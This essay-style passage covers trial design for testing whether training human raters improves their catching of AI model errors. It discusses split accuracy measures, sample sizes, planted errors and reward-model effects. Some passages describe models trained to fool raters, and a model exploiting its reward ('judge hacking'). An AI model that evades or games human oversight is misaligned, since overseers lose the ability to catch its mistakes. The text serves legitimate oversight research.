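Seeing an expert's verdicts might well improve a red-teamer's or rater's judgement, but a developer would need to run a trial to find out. Choosing what to measure is difficult because overseers can become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching a model's mistakes.

### Accuracy where the model is wrong

Shi and colleagues saw this with the AI help described earlier. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. For each item, the most common answer among three people counted as the human answer. They then split human accuracy in two:

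- q₁ is the share of items people get right among those the model gets right.
- q₀ is the share of items people get right among those the model gets wrong.

If the model is right on a share *m* of the items, people's overall accuracy is *m* × q₁ + (1 − *m*) × q₀. The model that split questions into parts for people was Google's Gemini, which alone was right on about 63% of the items. (That figure and the q₁ row below follow from other numbers in the paper.)

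| | Without help | With Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| q₁, where Gemini was right | about 78% | about 89% |
| q₀, where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The rise in q₁ added about seven points to overall accuracy, but the fall in q₀ took away about five. Someone who copied Gemini every time would have scored 63%, with a q₁ of 100% and a q₀ of zero, so the help moved people towards copying. A second kind of help, a choice of three answers from Claude Sonnet, had a similar effect, cutting q₀ from 36.7% to 20.6% and leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. With either kind of help, people also approved more of the unsafe plans in one set of items.

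A training course could do the same damage, for example by teaching raters how reliable a model usually is. A trial should therefore report q₀ and q₁ separately. When there are only two verdicts, q₀ is the catch rate and 1 − q₁ is the false-alarm rate. When there are more, q₀ is stricter than the catch rate, because a rater who replaces one wrong answer with another is still counted as wrong.

Shi and colleagues did not train anyone. Their comparisons are observational because they recruited people for each condition in separate studies and cannot show that assignment was random. They also describe two mistakes that nearly misled them and could easily recur in a training trial.

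One mistake was that the unassisted condition included older data, so on one set of questions about seven people voted on each item, compared with about three in the other conditions. Larger panels tend to vote more accurately, and this reversed the apparent effect of the help. The other mistake was that, on another set, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted responses because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of those given with Gemini's help. That accounted for most of the apparent benefit on that set. Trained raters will usually know the rating form better than untrained ones, so in a careless trial, training could appear to improve judgement when it only improved the formatting of answers.

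### Recording the first answer

Some researchers go further and ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot show whether a person recognised good advice or just happened to agree with it. About ten used a pair of measures that depend on the first answer:

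- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the right answer?
- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep the right answer?

Suppose a rater starts out wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. The rater also starts out right on ten questions that the AI gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on four. Relative AI reliance is 75% and relative self-reliance is 40%, so this rater defers to the AI too easily.

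These measures help explain a result, but they make a poor main outcome for a trial of training. They leave out every question that the person and the AI both get wrong at first, including the shared errors that overseers most need to notice. Training can also change which questions each measure counts. If a course helps people get some hard questions right at first, they may hold those answers less firmly, and their self-reliance could fall even though they had improved. This problem doesn't affect q₀, because the model's answer is right or wrong before any rater sees it.

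Asking raters for a first answer may also change how they behave. Shi and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. If raters don't normally give a first answer, a trial could ask only a random half of each group for one.

The answers people give before they get help can show whether they have learned something they can use on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracked how often an AI tool gave its most serious kind of warning the first time it checked a clinician's records, before the clinician had seen any advice on that visit. The results suggested that clinicians who used the tool had learned to avoid common mistakes. But because the measure was based on the tool's own warnings, they may partly have learned to write records that set off fewer of them.

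The final verdict still matters most, because people can notice an error and do nothing about it. Measuring only their opinion of the AI's work would miss this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet when they could revise their own ratings, they did so almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after seeing a planted error (21%).

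### Assigning people and choosing the test

A good trial starts with raters willing to take either of two courses. Everyone takes a short test, and a computer then assigns each person to one course at random. Before the courses begin, the researchers publish the main outcome they will measure, such as the catch rate three months later, and the largest rise in false alarms they would accept. This stops them from later picking whichever result looks best.

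The control course should take as long as the training, pay the same and seem just as useful. Otherwise trained raters might do better only because they had more practice or felt that the researchers expected more of them. If the control group rates the same practice answers but never sees the expert's verdicts, the trial measures the effect of those verdicts alone. If the control group watches videos on another subject instead, the result also includes the effect of practice.

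*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* makes such a comparison, between teaching novice baggage screeners to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item and training them on the threats themselves. The screeners then faced rare or hard-to-predict threats, as overseers do.

People are likely to try harder when they know they are being tested, so at least some test items should be hidden in ordinary work. Many airports already do this with X-ray machines that sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real bag and record whether the officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, officers who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

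Companies that buy ratings use a similar method. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each rater did nine tasks, two of which had answers that a reward model predicted with more than 99.99% confidence. Questions like these are good for catching careless raters but too easy to show whether a rater can find a subtle error.

The test needs questions whose answers the researchers know and the raters cannot easily find out, such as whether a program passes a hidden set of tests. Raters working from home may search the web or ask another AI. For most of their items, Shi and colleagues did not tell people whether they could search the web, and don't know who did.

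*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to account for such shortcuts. It defines an item's "AI floor" as the chance of passing it with the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill the item is meant to test. A higher floor makes each item less informative, so at the ability level the items are designed for, a test with a floor of *c* needs (1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*) times as many items to be as precise as a test with no floor. If raters could pass half the time by pasting each answer into a second AI, the test would need three times as many items.

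Researchers can estimate the floor in advance by trying the shortcut themselves. For them to be 95% confident that it works less than 10% of the time, it would need to fail 29 times in a row. Peh and colleagues stress that researchers should try the strongest shortcut they can think of, because simple copying can fail on an item that is still easy for someone who pastes it into the AI in pieces.

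### Testing what carries over

One test straight after the course would show only that people had learned something about the practice material. Later tests should change one thing at a time, so that a disappointing result has a clear explanation:

| Test | When | Subject | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Same day | Same | Same model |
| Delayed | Three months later | Same | Same model |
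| New subject | Three months later | New | Same model |
| New model | Three months later | Same | New model |
| Adapted opponent | Three months later | Same | Model trained to fool these raters |

Both groups should take every test, because a harder new model could hide a gain from training, as it could with red-teamers. Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of the test and recommend rechecking every item. Even a rewording that makes no difference to people can change how well an AI does on an item.

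Testing against an adapted opponent takes the most work. Researchers would train one model to write wrong answers that get past trained raters and another to write wrong answers that get past the control group, allowing both the same number of attempts. They would then test each group on new answers from its own opponent. Suppose the trained group catches 55% of an ordinary model's errors and the control group catches 40%, but the rates fall to 32% and 30% against their own opponents. The course would have helped raters catch an ordinary model's errors, but most of that benefit disappears once a model can learn from the raters. The people who help to train the opponents should not take the final test, since they might recognise the tricks.

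### How many raters a trial needs

Suppose the control group catches 40% of wrong answers and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. If every judgement were independent, each group would need to judge this many wrong answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

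The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, each group must judge 1,925 answers in total.

Judgements by the same rater are not independent, because some raters are better than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in judgements that comes from differences between raters. If each rater judges *k* wrong answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1) × the intraclass correlation. With 20 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 750 judgements of wrong answers, or 38 raters who each judge 100 answers, 20 of them wrong.

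The number of raters depends heavily on these assumptions:

| Change to the example | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Each rater judges 200 answers instead of 100 | 29 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 93 |
| Rise from 40% to 45% instead of 50% | about 150 |

Doubling each rater's workload therefore reduces each group by only nine raters. About a fifth of the people in the experiments with the *Missing* games did not complete the delayed test. If the same share dropped out here, each group would need to start with 48 raters.

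The same trial would measure false alarms fairly well, since each rater also judges 80 right answers. With a false-alarm rate of about 15% and the same correlation, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large increase in false alarms from a course that simply made people suspicious, but the trial could miss a smaller one.

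These calculations wrongly treat the test answers as interchangeable. Peh and colleagues cite research showing that a person's score on practical tasks depends heavily on which tasks they get. If all 76 raters saw the same 20 wrong answers, the result might reflect those 20 answers more than the course. Drawing each rater's set at random from several hundred wrong answers would be better, but collecting that many may be difficult. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 sets of questions, and their most common reason for rejecting one was that current models already got nearly every question right.

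The share of wrong answers in the test also affects how people behave. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Trained radiologists and security officers are also more likely to miss targets when they are rare. A course that works when a fifth of the answers are wrong may therefore do much less for someone auditing an agent that rarely misbehaves. But a test in which only 1% of the answers were wrong would require each group to judge 38,500 answers, even before allowing for differences between raters.

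A practical compromise would be to measure the effect of training on a test with many wrong answers, then use a longer, less precise test to check that the effect persists when wrong answers are rare. Training alone may not stop people from missing rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

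### Cheaper alternatives to training

Even a successful course might not be worth paying for, so a trial should compare trained raters with two cheaper options.

One baseline is to accept whatever the model says, which people in earlier experiments often failed to beat. A more realistic baseline is to accept the model's answer when its confidence is high and ask a person when it is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, the model was more accurate than people when its confidence was high and less accurate when its confidence was low. Training raters for the low-confidence cases could therefore help even if the model is more accurate than they are overall. It would not help catch the model's confident mistakes, because people would never see them.

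Combining human and model judgments well is hard. Shi and colleagues found that unassisted panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for choosing between people and the model scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the two was better. A trial should therefore also measure the accuracy of the combined system, since a developer gains little from better raters if it can't tell when to follow them.

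The other option is to select the best untrained people. *XRIndex* describes a brief test that identifies people who are good at spotting threats in X-ray images. It is intended for events such as the Olympics, where organisers have to recruit many inexperienced screeners. A rating company could similarly test candidates on a sample of its ordinary work.

With the figures from the sample-size example, hiring the untrained applicants who score best on a test would achieve as much as the course. With a catch rate of 40% and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, raters' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Suppose a company tests applicants on 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hires the top quarter. If ability follows a bell curve, those hired would catch about 59% of the errors on the hiring test, partly through luck, and about 50% on a new test.

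The company would have to test about 150 applicants to hire 38, which may cost more or less than the course. A trial can compare selection with training with little extra work by using the test that everyone took before the courses. The researchers would pick the top quarter of the control group on that test and compare their later results with those of the whole trained group. They should not pick people by their final test results, because that would count luck as skill.

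Trials should also report the time raters spend on each answer next to the catch rate. If trained raters catch more errors only because they take twice as long, a developer could tell untrained raters to slow down instead. Shi and colleagues found that people who took much longer were not consistently more accurate, so researchers can't assume that extra time explains a gain, or rule it out, without measuring it.

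### When nobody knows the right answer

Many of the most important outputs, such as a long argument that a model is safe, have no answer key. Researchers can instead plant errors, rely on experts or wait to see what happens.

When researchers plant errors, they know for certain what at least some of the mistakes are. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The planted bugs were harder for people to find, and usually more serious, than the bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary work. Neither set is representative, because the planted bugs were not the ones a model would naturally make, and the set from ordinary work left out every bug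 that the first rater had missed.

People may also learn to spot signs that an error was planted, rather than the error itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport officers examine 600 of the altered X-rays. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags, so careful placement made a large difference. McAleese and colleagues tested for this problem by training AI models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and found that small models struggled to do so.

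In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers first tried to tell an original experiment from a copy with an added flaw. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and important. This is a sensible check before a trial, because raters would otherwise lose marks for approving a copy that was actually fine.

The people who plant errors may also overlook whole categories of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of adding a mistake. A test made up only of false statements would not have revealed this weakness, which human overseers may well share. People also can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of, and these are the most likely to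 survive when a model learns from its raters' approval.

Experts can judge a model's natural mistakes, but they often disagree. In the primary care study, two physicians checked the same records for errors, and their agreement scores were only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mistakes in the reference answers can distort a trial's results. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the experts mislabel a random tenth of the wrong answers and a random tenth of the right ones. They will label 26 answers as wrong, but only 18 of those will be wrong, so an overseer who never made a mistake would appear to catch 69% of the errors. A true rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50% would look like a rise of about seven points, and the trial would need nearly twice as many judgements to detect it. Shi and colleagues required their reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, about the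 level in this example.

When they have no reliable reference, some researchers judge ratings by how well two separate groups of raters agree. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) did this to test whether translation ratings improve when someone reviews them a second time. But both groups can make the same error. The study also planted false error marks in the first set of ratings. On average, reviewers removed most of them, but a minority often left them in. A trial should therefore look at individual results, because a course could improve the average without helping the reviewers who hardly check.

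Later outcomes, when they exist, are the most convincing evidence of whether a rater judged an output correctly. AISI is interested in outputs whose quality people could in theory establish, even if they can't do so immediately. But an outcome usually appears only if someone accepted the output. If a rater rejects a program and nobody runs it, no later outcome will show whether the rejection was right. Outcomes alone would reveal missed errors but not false alarms. A developer could correct this by running a random sample of the rejected programs in a secure test environment.

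### Testing the model that learns from the raters

When raters produce training data, the developer mainly cares about the resulting model. A trial could test whether training the raters improves that model. Trained and untrained raters would compare the same pairs of answers. Researchers would train one reward model on each group's labels, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same AI. They would score both copies against an answer key that wasn't used to train either one, to see which was right more often.

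This kind of comparison can detect differences in label quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of cleaning up the data for a reward model. Data checked by people raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while data checked only by AI models raised it by 0.1, which could easily be chance. The people worked with guidelines and tools, but the comparison didn't test whether training them would help.

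Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to follow a rule when choosing between short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Algorithms that learn from such choices have to assume a rule that people follow, such as favouring the route with the most points so far or the route with the best decisions. Participants who learned a rule followed it closely, and an algorithm that assumed the same rule learned more accurately how the vehicle gained and lost points.

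That result shows that training raters can improve what an algorithm learns from them. However, participants learned to express their preferences in a particular way, which is different from noticing errors. The effect also disappeared for one of the rules when people had to apply what they had learned to a new task, possibly because the work was too tiring.

Testing the final model can't replace testing the raters directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that results are very sensitive to data quality, but that it is still unclear how the quality of ratings affects a model's later performance. One reason may be that some errors do more harm than others. A reward model can largely average out random slips over thousands of comparisons, so a developer could get the benefit of fewer slips by buying more labels instead. But if most raters prefer answers with invented statistics, more labels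 will only reinforce that preference. A course that reduced random slips could therefore raise the raters' scores and leave the model almost unchanged.

A single pair of models would also be weak evidence, however many raters produced the labels, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently. The researchers should repeat the process with different subsets of raters and different random starting points. They should also compare the models at several stages of training, because judge hacking may appear only after a model has had many attempts to exploit its reward. Labels that look equally good early on could therefore lead to very different models later.
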